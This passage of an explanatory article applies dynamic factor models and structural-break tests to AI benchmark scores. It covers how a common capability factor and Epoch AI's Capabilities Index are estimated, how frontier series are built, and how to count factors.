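# Testing for breaks in a common AI capability factor with dynamic factor models

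## The common factor and what can change in it

A common AI capability factor is a single hidden quantity that accounts for how scores on many AI benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and SWE-bench Verified consists of programming problems from real software projects. Economists use dynamic factor models to study employment, output and sales figures, which also move together. In these models, a few hidden factors drive many observed series over time.

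Econometric tests for structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in a model's parameters, are useful for evaluating claims that AI progress has sped up. A run of record scores may come from faster growth in the shared capability, from a change in how the benchmarks respond to that capability, or from one benchmark alone. Some of the tests can help to distinguish these cases.

### The table of scores

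The data form a table with one row per AI model, in order of release date, and one column per benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a table of 39 models, from February 2019 to December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the cells hold a score, and the gaps have a pattern. Early benchmarks have few scores for late models, and newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. MMLU scores are available for 77% of the models and SWE-bench Verified scores for 21%.

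Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, worked with a larger table of 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that runs every model itself. (A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so a single model can fill several rows.)

In both tables, the columns tend to rise together. Krakauer found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, averaging 0.82, though in a different selection the coding benchmark HumanEval and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro correlated at only 0.04. Across the 96 configurations with complete scores in Zhu's table, every pair of columns correlates positively, and the first principal component (the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation) accounts for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically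 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human cognitive test batteries at 40 to 60%.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because later models do better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu subtracted a date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a dominant factor remained. Anyone measuring the pace of progress should keep the trend, since it is what they are trying to measure.

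### The factor equation

The simplest model of such a table has one factor and one equation:

x_it = a_i + λ_i F_t + e_it

The subscript i stands for a benchmark and t for a position in time. In words:

- x_it is the score on benchmark i at time t.
- F_t is the capability factor at time t. Nobody observes it directly; the analyst has to infer it from the scores.
- λ_i (lambda) is the loading of benchmark i: how strongly its score responds to a one-unit change in the factor.
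- a_i is the intercept, the score that benchmark i would show with the factor at zero. On a common scale, a hard benchmark has a low intercept.
- e_it is the idiosyncratic component, the part of the score that the common factor does not explain. It covers measurement error and also real strengths or weaknesses that show up on one benchmark only.

If the analyst rescales every benchmark and the factor to a variance of one, each loading in this one-factor model is the correlation between its benchmark and the factor. In the study of 156 language models, all ten loadings exceeded 0.76.

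Econometric papers often omit the intercept because economists usually subtract each series' average first. The intercept is worth keeping for AI benchmarks because they differ a lot in difficulty, and a benchmark's difficulty can change, for example when its maintainers remove faulty questions.

The factor has no natural unit. Doubling F_t everywhere and halving every loading leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the analyst must choose a scale by convention. One option is to set the factor's variance to one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

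### What makes the model dynamic

The equation so far does not depend on the order of the rows, so shuffling the models would give the same loadings. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed factor analysis in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and people in a sample have no natural order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise gives each AI model one capability number and assumes no link between one model's number and the next.

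A dynamic factor model adds a second equation, a law of motion for the factor. A simple version is

F_t = μ + φ F_(t−1) + η_t

where φ (phi) measures how much of the factor's last value carries over, μ (mu) is a constant push, and η_t (eta) is a shock, the part of the movement that the past does not predict. *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2023) uses essentially this form, without the constant and with room for several factors. When φ equals one, the factor keeps all its past gains and adds μ per period on average, which seems a reasonable first description of AI capability. A change of pace is then a change in μ.

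Economists turned to factor models because the obvious alternative, a vector autoregression, needs too many parameters. In a vector autoregression, each series depends on the past values of all the series. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, count n(3n+1)/2 parameters for the simplest version with n series, or 610 for 20 series and 15,050 for 100. Fifty years of quarterly data give only 200 observations of each series. A one-factor model of the same 100 series, with the factor's variance fixed, needs 100 loadings, 100 idiosyncratic variances and one coefficient for the law of motion, or 201 parameters in all.

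Economists used many series at once before dynamic factor models existed. Burns and Mitchell's 1946 study of business cycles drew on 1,277 series, according to Stock and Watson's *Twenty Years of Time Series Econometrics in Ten Pictures* (2017). John Geweke, and then Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims, introduced dynamic factor models in 1977.

The models fit surprisingly well. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, extracted a single factor from 58 quarterly series on US economic activity and used it to explain four broad aggregates they had left out of the estimation. The factor accounted for 73% of the variation in GDP growth and 92% of the variation in employment growth. Central banks now use such models to estimate current growth before the official figures are published.

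AI data differ from economic data in at least two ways. Economists normally remove trends from their series before they fit the model, but the claims about AI are about the trend. Also, an economic table has one row per quarter, while an AI table has one row per model, and a small, cheap model may be released a week after a large one. If a law of motion were applied across all the rows, that release would appear as a collapse in capability. The analyst therefore has to build a sensible time series first, for example from the models that each set a new record on the factor at release (the frontier series).

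### Four events behind a surprising score

Suppose a new model gets a much higher score than anybody expected. The two equations allow four kinds of explanation.

Ordinary progress moves the factor all the time, and a single large step may just be a large shock η_t under an unchanged law of motion. A factor break occurs when the law itself changes, so that the factor's level, slope or variance is different from then on. The claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024 is a claim that the slope changed in this way.

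In a loading break, capability moves as before, but the loadings change, so the benchmarks respond to it differently. This can happen when a benchmark is close to its ceiling. Krakauer's growth curve for the best MMLU scores flattens out at 94%, and near that level even a large gain in capability can add very little to the score. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, stress that the two kinds of break call for quite different interpretations. Their example is the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s when many US economic series became less volatile at the same time. A fall in the variance of the common factor explains this more naturally than a separate, proportional change in every loading.

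A new factor may have appeared if some models have acquired an ability that several benchmarks measure but the old factor does not cover. One number per model would then no longer be enough. Krakauer sees a hint of this after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on. Krakauer says that these four models cannot confirm a second factor. An extra factor also need not be new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" for the mix of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

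Finally, the score on just one benchmark may have jumped. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have trained heavily on that type of task. In the equation, this is a large e_it, or a shift in the intercept a_i if the jump persists for all later models.

An example with invented numbers shows how the events differ. Three benchmarks, A, B and C, have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 on the common factor. The factor starts at zero, and there is no noise.

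| Event | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor rises by one unit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The factor rises by two units | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B's loading doubles, then the factor rises by one unit | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| A second factor appears with loadings 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and both factors rise by one unit | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| B jumps by 0.8 by itself and the factor stays still | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

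Benchmark B gains 1.6 in three of these rows, so someone who followed only B could not tell faster progress from a doubled loading or a second factor. They could distinguish the three cases by also looking at A and C.

Even so, a single new model may not show whether B's loading has doubled. If the factor rises by one unit and B also jumps by 0.8 independently of the factor, the changes are 1.0, 1.6 and 0.5, the same as with the doubled loading. Only the next release can distinguish these explanations. If the factor rises by another unit, B will rise by 1.6 if its loading has doubled, by 0.8 if the jump was a lasting shift in its intercept, and not at all if the jump was a one-off that disappears with the next model.

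The size of the change also depends on the factor's starting value. If the factor started at 3 instead of zero, the same doubled loading and one-unit rise would take B's factor-driven part from 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to 1.6 × 4 = 6.4, an increase of 4.0. If the factor started at zero and all three loadings doubled at once, the changes would be 2.0, 1.6 and 1.0. A two-unit rise in the factor with the original loadings would produce the same changes, so we could not tell from the scores alone which had happened.

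Loading changes cause less trouble when they are mostly unrelated to one another. *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* (Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2012) proved that the standard estimate of the factor can then remain consistent despite fairly large shifts, because they largely cancel in an average over many series. But twelve benchmarks give much less to average over than the 207 series in Stock and Watson's main economic model, so AI analysts should probably not rely too heavily on this result.

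### The vocabulary of break tests

Koo and colleagues use "structural break" to mean a discrete change at some point in time. Structural stability means that the same parameters hold over the whole record. A break test takes stability as its null hypothesis and measures how badly the data fit it.

A break date counts as known when the analyst chooses it before the test, usually because of an outside event. Economists have used known dates to test whether the US central bank followed a different rule under different chairmen, and one could test whether the factor's slope changed with the first reasoning model. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result at the chosen date may come from a change at another date.

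When the break date is unknown, the analyst computes the test statistic for every plausible date and keeps the largest value. The largest of many values is more likely to be high by chance than the value at a single date chosen in advance, so the test requires a higher critical value.

A false alarm is a rejection of stability when nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of stable cases, but the risk of at least one grows with the number of tests. An analyst who tests twelve benchmarks separately at that level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. For a sequential search for up to five breaks, Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% level for each test, which keeps the risk for the whole search at 5% or below.

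Power is the probability that a test detects a real break. It grows with the size of the break and the number of observations on both sides of it, and shrinks with noise. A test on four recent models has little power, so finding no break is very weak evidence that nothing changed.

Someone judging a surprising score therefore needs to know which of the four events has happened and how sure they can be of the answer.

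## Extracting a capability factor from benchmark scores

An analyst can turn a table of benchmark scores into one capability number per AI model in two main ways. If nearly every model has a score on nearly every benchmark, the analyst can take the first principal component, which amounts to a weighted average of the scores. If most of the cells are empty, the analyst can fit a statistical model in the style of item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing. IRT places test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty on one scale and uses an S-shaped curve to relate the gap between them to the expected score.

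### Principal components on a complete table

The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise each benchmark: subtract its average from every score and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Find one weight per benchmark, with squares that add up to one, so that the weighted sum of the standardised scores varies as much as possible from model to model. (These weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, which any statistics package can compute.)
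3. Take each model's weighted sum as its estimate of the factor.
4. Multiply each weight by the standard deviation of these sums to get the benchmark's loading.

Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. By symmetry, they get the same weight, 1/√3, or about 0.58. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so each loading is 1/√3 × √2.6 ≈ 0.93. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on all three benchmarks scores 1.07 standard deviations above average on the factor. If it is one standard deviation above average on only one benchmark and average on the others, its factor score is 0.36. A jump on one benchmark therefore still moves the factor estimate, but only a third as much as an equal jump on all three.

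*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families, using eight benchmarks. The first component was a weighted average of all eight benchmark scores and captured nearly 80% of their variation. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is some evidence that the component measures more than a quirk of the eight benchmarks, since training compute wasn't used to construct it.

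Fewer than 1% of the scores in that table were missing, and Ruan and colleagues filled them in by PCA imputation. A common version of this method fills the empty cells with column averages, extracts the components, replaces the filled-in values with those the components predict, and repeats until the values barely change. This is harmless when few scores are missing but much riskier when the filled-in values outnumber the real ones.

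Dropping the incomplete rows is also a problem because it would remove more than three quarters of Zhu's leaderboard table. A table covering a longer period may have no complete rows, because a language benchmark from 2016 and a software benchmark from 2025 may have no models in common.

Principal component analysis also models each score as a linear function of the factor. A percentage score cannot keep rising linearly over a long period, because it has to level off before 100%.

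### A logistic curve for an incomplete table

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with both problems through one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets a predicted score of 50%.

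A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability, and the slope is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points.

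The equation allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose an old benchmark P and a new benchmark Q both have a slope of one, and some model scores 88% on P and 12% on Q. On the logistic curve, its capability is two units above P's difficulty and two units below Q's, so Q is four units harder than P. A later model that scores 50% on Q has a capability equal to Q's difficulty, which puts it four units above P's difficulty even if nobody ran it on P. Fitting the equation makes all such comparisons at once.

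The paper's data came from Epoch AI's own evaluations and from outside sources such as leaderboards. The dataset excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these give little information about how the benchmarks relate to one another. It also excludes systems built for a single benchmark, and it uses the highest score where a model had several on the same benchmark. The final dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs.

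The researchers then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by regularised least squares. The algorithm starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, and adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty, are as low as possible. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out this quantity for the least-squares version of the index:

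Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × [Σ_b (α_b² + D_b²) + Σ_m C_m²]

M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The first sum includes only observed scores, so missing scores do not need to be filled in. The data have to determine M + 2B − 2 values, which is 253 for a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The penalty keeps the values finite. Without it, if a model scored 100% on every benchmark it took, a higher capability estimate would always fit slightly better, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

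The fit takes a few seconds. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81 against the actual results.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores cannot determine all the values in the logistic equation, because different sets of values give the same predictions.

Two kinds of change to the parameters leave every predicted score the same. The first is adding a constant, such as 10, to every capability and every difficulty, because capability and difficulty enter the model only through their difference, C_m − D_b. The second is rescaling, which is also possible in the factor equation. For example, we can double all capabilities and difficulties if we halve the slopes. We can even multiply capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minus one, which would give the strongest models the lowest capabilities.

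The researchers removed both problems by fixing the parameters of one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande. They set its difficulty to zero, which rules out shifts, and its slope to one, which rules out rescaling and reversal. A capability of zero then corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 50%, and a capability of one to 73%. The penalty alone would also favour one of the equivalent solutions, but which one would depend on the data, so fits to different data would not be comparable. Fixing WinoGrande's parameters assumes that the benchmark stays the same over time.

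The choice of zero and unit does not affect a claim about acceleration. It multiplies the slope of the capability trend by the same constant before and after a break, so the ratio of the two slopes stays the same.

But the ratio does depend on using the logistic curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose we instead measured capability by G = e^C and replaced C_m in the equation with ln G_m. Every predicted score would be the same, but steady growth of 0.55 a year in C would become growth of 73% a year in G, so G would rise ever more steeply. We cannot determine from benchmark scores alone which scale is right, so a claim that progress accelerated on the ECI is a claim about progress on a logistic scale.

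### The link to the factor equation

To see the logistic equation as a factor model, take the log-odds of the score. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. This undoes the logistic function:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b) = −α_b D_b + α_b C_m

On the log-odds scale, the slope α_b corresponds to the loading λ_i in the factor equation, x_it = a_i + λ_i F_t + e_it, and −α_b D_b corresponds to the intercept a_i.

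For example, the published capabilities are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting). A hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.0 has a loading of 2 and an intercept of −4.

| Model | Capability | Log-odds | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | −4 + 2 × 1.60 = −0.8 | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | −4 + 2 × 2.65 = 1.3 | 79% |

The gain in capability is 1.05 units, which adds 2.1 to the log-odds and 48 percentage points to the score. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of zero, the log-odds would also rise by 2.1, but the score would only go from 96.1% to 99.5%. In raw percentages, every benchmark seems to respond less and less to capability as its scores approach 100%, so an analyst who looks for changes in loadings should work with log-odds or the logistic curve.

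The intercept here also depends on the loading. If the invented benchmark's slope doubled to 4 and its difficulty stayed at 2.0, the intercept would fall from −4 to −8. GPT-5's predicted score would rise to 93%, and GPT-4's would fall to 17%. A test for a change in the intercept may therefore give a positive result when the slope changes.

The least-squares fit does not exactly match the factor equation because the two treat errors differently. The factor equation adds an error to x_it, while the fit measures errors in percentage points of the score. A two-point error moves the log-odds by 0.08 if the score goes from 50% to 52%, but by 1.1 if it goes from 97% to 99%. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds. Converting all the scores to log-odds and running an ordinary factor analysis would therefore give far too much influence to tiny differences near the ceiling.

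### The construction and scale of the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this model to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, covering 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The index has two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the WinoGrande scale, they are at 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 ECI points, and one unit to about 24. Converting a slope to ECI points means dividing it by the same number, so the invented benchmark above, with a slope of 2, would have a slope of about 0.084 per ECI point, close to WeirdML's.

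We can convert the 2025 capabilities in this way and compare them with the ECI values that Epoch AI published for its data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Capability, 2025 fit | Converted to the ECI scale | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
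| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The values differ by up to 1.5 points, even though these models did not change. All the models are fitted jointly, so adding new models or scores changes the estimates for old ones. Anyone who runs a break test on the ECI should keep a copy of the data they used.

An ECI value means little by itself, but it can be interpreted by comparing it with the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, and a capability gain of about 0.19 units corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. That gain equals 4.5 ECI points, close to the rule of thumb of about 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gave when it released the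 index.

In 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI switched to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The new method keeps the logistic curve but changes three other things.

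- **Noise.** Each benchmark has its own noise level, which is highest for predicted scores of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With a standard deviation of 10 points at 50%, it would be 4.4 points at 95%.
- **Zero and unit.** No single benchmark is the reference any more. The difficulties of all benchmarks must add up to zero, and their slopes must have a geometric mean of one. Epoch AI converts the results to the scale with the two anchors afterwards.
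- **Inclusion.** A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that has only very high or very low scores does not get a value.

The new model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They could, because the log-odds are 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, so the cut-off determines how far above the benchmark's difficulty a perfect score appears to put an AI model. The strongest AI models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and they matter most for a claim about recent acceleration.

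The anchor models have no uncertainty intervals because their values are fixed. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, so the width would be different with other anchors. In the September 2026 data, which still came from the least-squares version, GPT-5.1 had a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while Claude Fable 5, which is further from the anchors, had one of 159.3 to 165.8.

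### Adding a law of motion

The ECI is not a dynamic factor model, since Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date. To make it one, we could add a random walk with drift, which is the earlier law of motion with φ equal to one, adjusted for uneven gaps between releases:

C_j = C_(j−1) + μΔ_j + η_j

The index j numbers the models in the frontier series, and Δ_j is the time in years since the previous model, so μ is now the average gain per year. The variance of the shock η_j should grow with Δ_j, since shocks have more time to accumulate over a longer gap.

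The standard method for estimating such a model is the Kalman filter, which goes through the series in order. At each step, it predicts the next capability from the last estimate and the drift, then corrects the prediction with the new AI model's scores. The correction is larger when the scores are more precise relative to the prediction.

Suppose the last frontier model has an estimated capability of 150, with a variance of 2, and the next one comes out three months later. With a drift of 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models since September 2024, the predicted capability of the new model is 153.5. If the shock adds a variance of 2, the prediction has a variance of 4. The new model's benchmark scores alone give an estimate of 157, also with a variance of 4. The filter gives the 3.5-point difference a weight of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the new estimate is 155.25, with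 a variance of 2. If the model had only a few noisy scores, with a variance of 12, the weight would be 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25 and the estimate would be 154.4.

The analyst can also use the surprises to estimate the drift and the variances. For any proposed values, the filter gives a prediction for each new model and a variance for that prediction, which together determine how probable the whole series is. The analyst chooses the values that make the series most probable. The filter can handle missing scores because the correction step uses whatever scores are available. A second pass that runs backward through the series, called smoothing, uses the scores of later models to improve the estimates for earlier ones.

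The basic Kalman filter assumes linear relationships and normally distributed noise, but benchmark scores follow an S-curve. The analyst can approximate the curve with a straight line around each prediction. Alternatively, the analyst can keep Epoch AI's Bayesian model but use the random walk as the prior on capability, in place of the flat prior that treats all values between −50 and 50 on the raw scale as equally likely.

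The law of motion would make the estimates less noisy, particularly for models with few scores. It would also let an analyst test directly for a change in μ while accounting for the uncertainty about each model's capability. With the ECI, the analyst has to estimate the capabilities first and then fit a trend to them. If the analyst treats those estimates as exact when fitting the trend, the results will look more certain than they are. Epoch AI reduces this problem by repeating the trend fit on 500 resampled versions of the index.

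The main drawback is that the law of motion pulls the estimates for surprising models towards the old trend. In the example, half of the surprise disappeared. Suppose the true pace rises from 6 to 14 points a year, while the filter still uses a drift of 6 and a weight of 0.5. True capability then rises by 3.5 points each quarter. Without noise, the estimates would rise by 2.5 points in the first quarter after the change, 3.0 in the second and 3.25 in the third. A sharp break would look gradual, and a test soon after it would understate its size.

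Adding dynamics also makes the estimated trend depend on the model's assumptions about time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that frontier capability rises roughly linearly over time, which is a real finding because the fit did not use dates. If we added a random walk with constant drift, a linear trend would tell us little, because the model would already assume one. It seems best to use the static estimates to see what the series looks like, and to test for a break with a dynamic model whose drift can change at the suspected date.

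### The frontier series

The frontier series is a running maximum: go through the models in order of release, and keep a model only if its capability is higher than that of every earlier model. The September 2026 data from Epoch AI include these releases from late 2025:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | fixed | Yes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 | Yes |
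| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | Yes |

The series includes GPT-5 Pro because it beat the previous record by 0.3 points, and it excludes GPT-5.1, which fell 0.7 points short of the record. Both differences are small compared with the intervals, so a refit could easily change which models are included.

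The running maximum also tends to select overestimates. If two models are equally capable and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher estimate will be 1.1 points too high on average. The highest of five such estimates will be 2.3 points too high on average. So if companies released more models per year at the same true capability, the measured frontier would rise a little. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because models share benchmarks, which makes their errors partly the same.

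Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) built its time series in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. The first was the running maximum. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which avoids selecting models by score. The other two converted the running maximum to a daily series, one by carrying each record forward until it was broken and the other by drawing straight lines between records, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. A daily series contains hundreds of values from a few dozen models, so a break test that treats each day as a separate observation will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

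An analyst can also define the frontier within a group of models. For its September 2026 trends, Epoch AI kept one running maximum for reasoning models, with 13 members, and another for non-reasoning models, with 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash counts as a record in the non-reasoning series in February 2025, at 135.8, although o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. This grouping is fine for comparing two kinds of model, but it requires the analyst to assume where the division lies, so it cannot replace a search for an unknown break date.

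### Saturated, aggregated and duplicated benchmarks

Capability estimates are less precise when scores lie near the flat ends of the S-curve. The curve's steepness at a score s is α_b × s × (1 − s). On a benchmark with a slope of 2, an error of one percentage point moves the implied capability by 0.02 units (about 0.5 ECI points) at a score of 50%, but by 0.17 units (about 4 ECI points) at 97%. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore provides little information about how far the newest models have advanced, and the estimate has to rely on harder benchmarks.

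Most models score close to zero on new, hard benchmarks, so the data do not show at what capability level scores begin to rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Estimates for the newest models can therefore depend on benchmarks whose difficulty is uncertain, and may change when more models take them.

The logistic curve also runs from 0% to 100%, while many benchmarks do not. Guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, and faulty questions may put the ceiling below 100%. If the ceiling is at 94% and the curve does not allow for it, a benchmark with a slope of 2 will place every model that reaches the ceiling about 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is. That would make progress seem to slow. For one of the indices in its April 2026 study, Epoch AI corrected for both limits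 by rescaling scores so that the guessing rate became 0% and the ceiling became 100%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

The ECI is also limited because it uses one overall score per benchmark, while standard IRT uses the result on each question. Epoch AI's researchers chose overall scores because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they cared more about covering a wide range of benchmarks than about question-level detail. As a result, MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the least-squares fit as a single number per model, with the same weight as a benchmark of fifty questions.

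Splitting a benchmark changes the capability estimate. Suppose a model's score on benchmark A implies a capability of 2.0 and its score on benchmark B implies 3.0, with equal precision, so the combined estimate is about 2.5. If B is then published as two halves with separate scores, it counts twice and the estimate rises to about 2.67, even though no model has answered any new questions. Including two benchmarks with very similar content has nearly the same effect.

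Fitting at the question level avoids the arbitrary effect of splitting. For a mathematics index, Epoch AI fitted the probability that model i answers question j correctly as σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the model's ability, a_j is the question's slope and b_j is its difficulty. This two-parameter logistic model has the same form as the ECI equation. To fix the scale, Epoch AI gave one question of median difficulty a slope of one and a difficulty of zero. Similar questions still count repeatedly, so the choice of questions remains important.

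The mix of subjects can even decide which model leads. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. An index with more software benchmarks could have put Fable 5.1 first and left Astra out of the frontier series.

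These subject scores keep the benchmark slopes and difficulties from the overall fit and re-estimate the capabilities from part of the scores. They are useful for comparing models, or for noticing that one has jumped ahead in mathematics. But Epoch AI warns against using them to compare long-run progress between subjects, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. This scaling largely removes what a break test on the difference between the mathematics and software trends would be meant to detect.

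## Checking whether one factor is enough

An index with one number per AI model can't show that one model is better at software and another at mathematics. If those differences are large and systematic, the scores contain a second factor. An analyst who tests only the first factor for a break may then miss a change in the second, or mistake it for general progress.

### Counting the factors

Principal component analysis produces as many components as there are benchmarks, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. Most rules use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each component's eigenvalue is its variance, on a scale where each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. For Zhu's 96 complete rows and 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, so the first component accounts for 9.53/12, or 79.4%, of the variance.

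A share of variance has no natural cut-off, and even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, uses random data to set the cut-off:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Generate many tables of independent random numbers with the same number of rows and columns, and compute their eigenvalues.
3. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. Compare the second with the second, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

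Zhu's random tables gave thresholds of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. The first eigenvalue from the real data is far above its threshold, but the second is only 0.91, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

This is weaker evidence against a second factor than it looks. The twelve eigenvalues sum to 12, so the first leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second eigenvalue would have to be 64% of that remainder to reach 1.57. Parallel analysis is good at showing that a first factor exists, but it has little power to detect a second when the first is this large.

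Economists more often use the information criteria that Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed in 2002. One of them chooses the number of factors k that makes this quantity smallest:

ln V(k) + k × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T))

V(k) is the average squared error that remains after k components, N is the number of series and T the number of observations. The first term falls with every added factor, and the second is a penalty that rises. With N = 12 and T = 96, the penalty is 0.23 per factor, and Zhu's eigenvalues give these values:

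| Factors | Variance left over | ln V(k) | Penalty | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.206 | −1.58 | 0.23 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 0.130 | −2.04 | 0.47 | −1.57 |

Two factors therefore score better than one on this criterion. Zhu computed the Bayesian information criterion, on which four factors scored best. But Bai and Ng's proof requires both N and T to grow large, and twelve is a small number of benchmarks. Such criteria can also improve when factors that explain very little are added, so they are not enough on their own to show that Zhu's table reflects several distinct abilities.

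### Testing the extra factors by prediction

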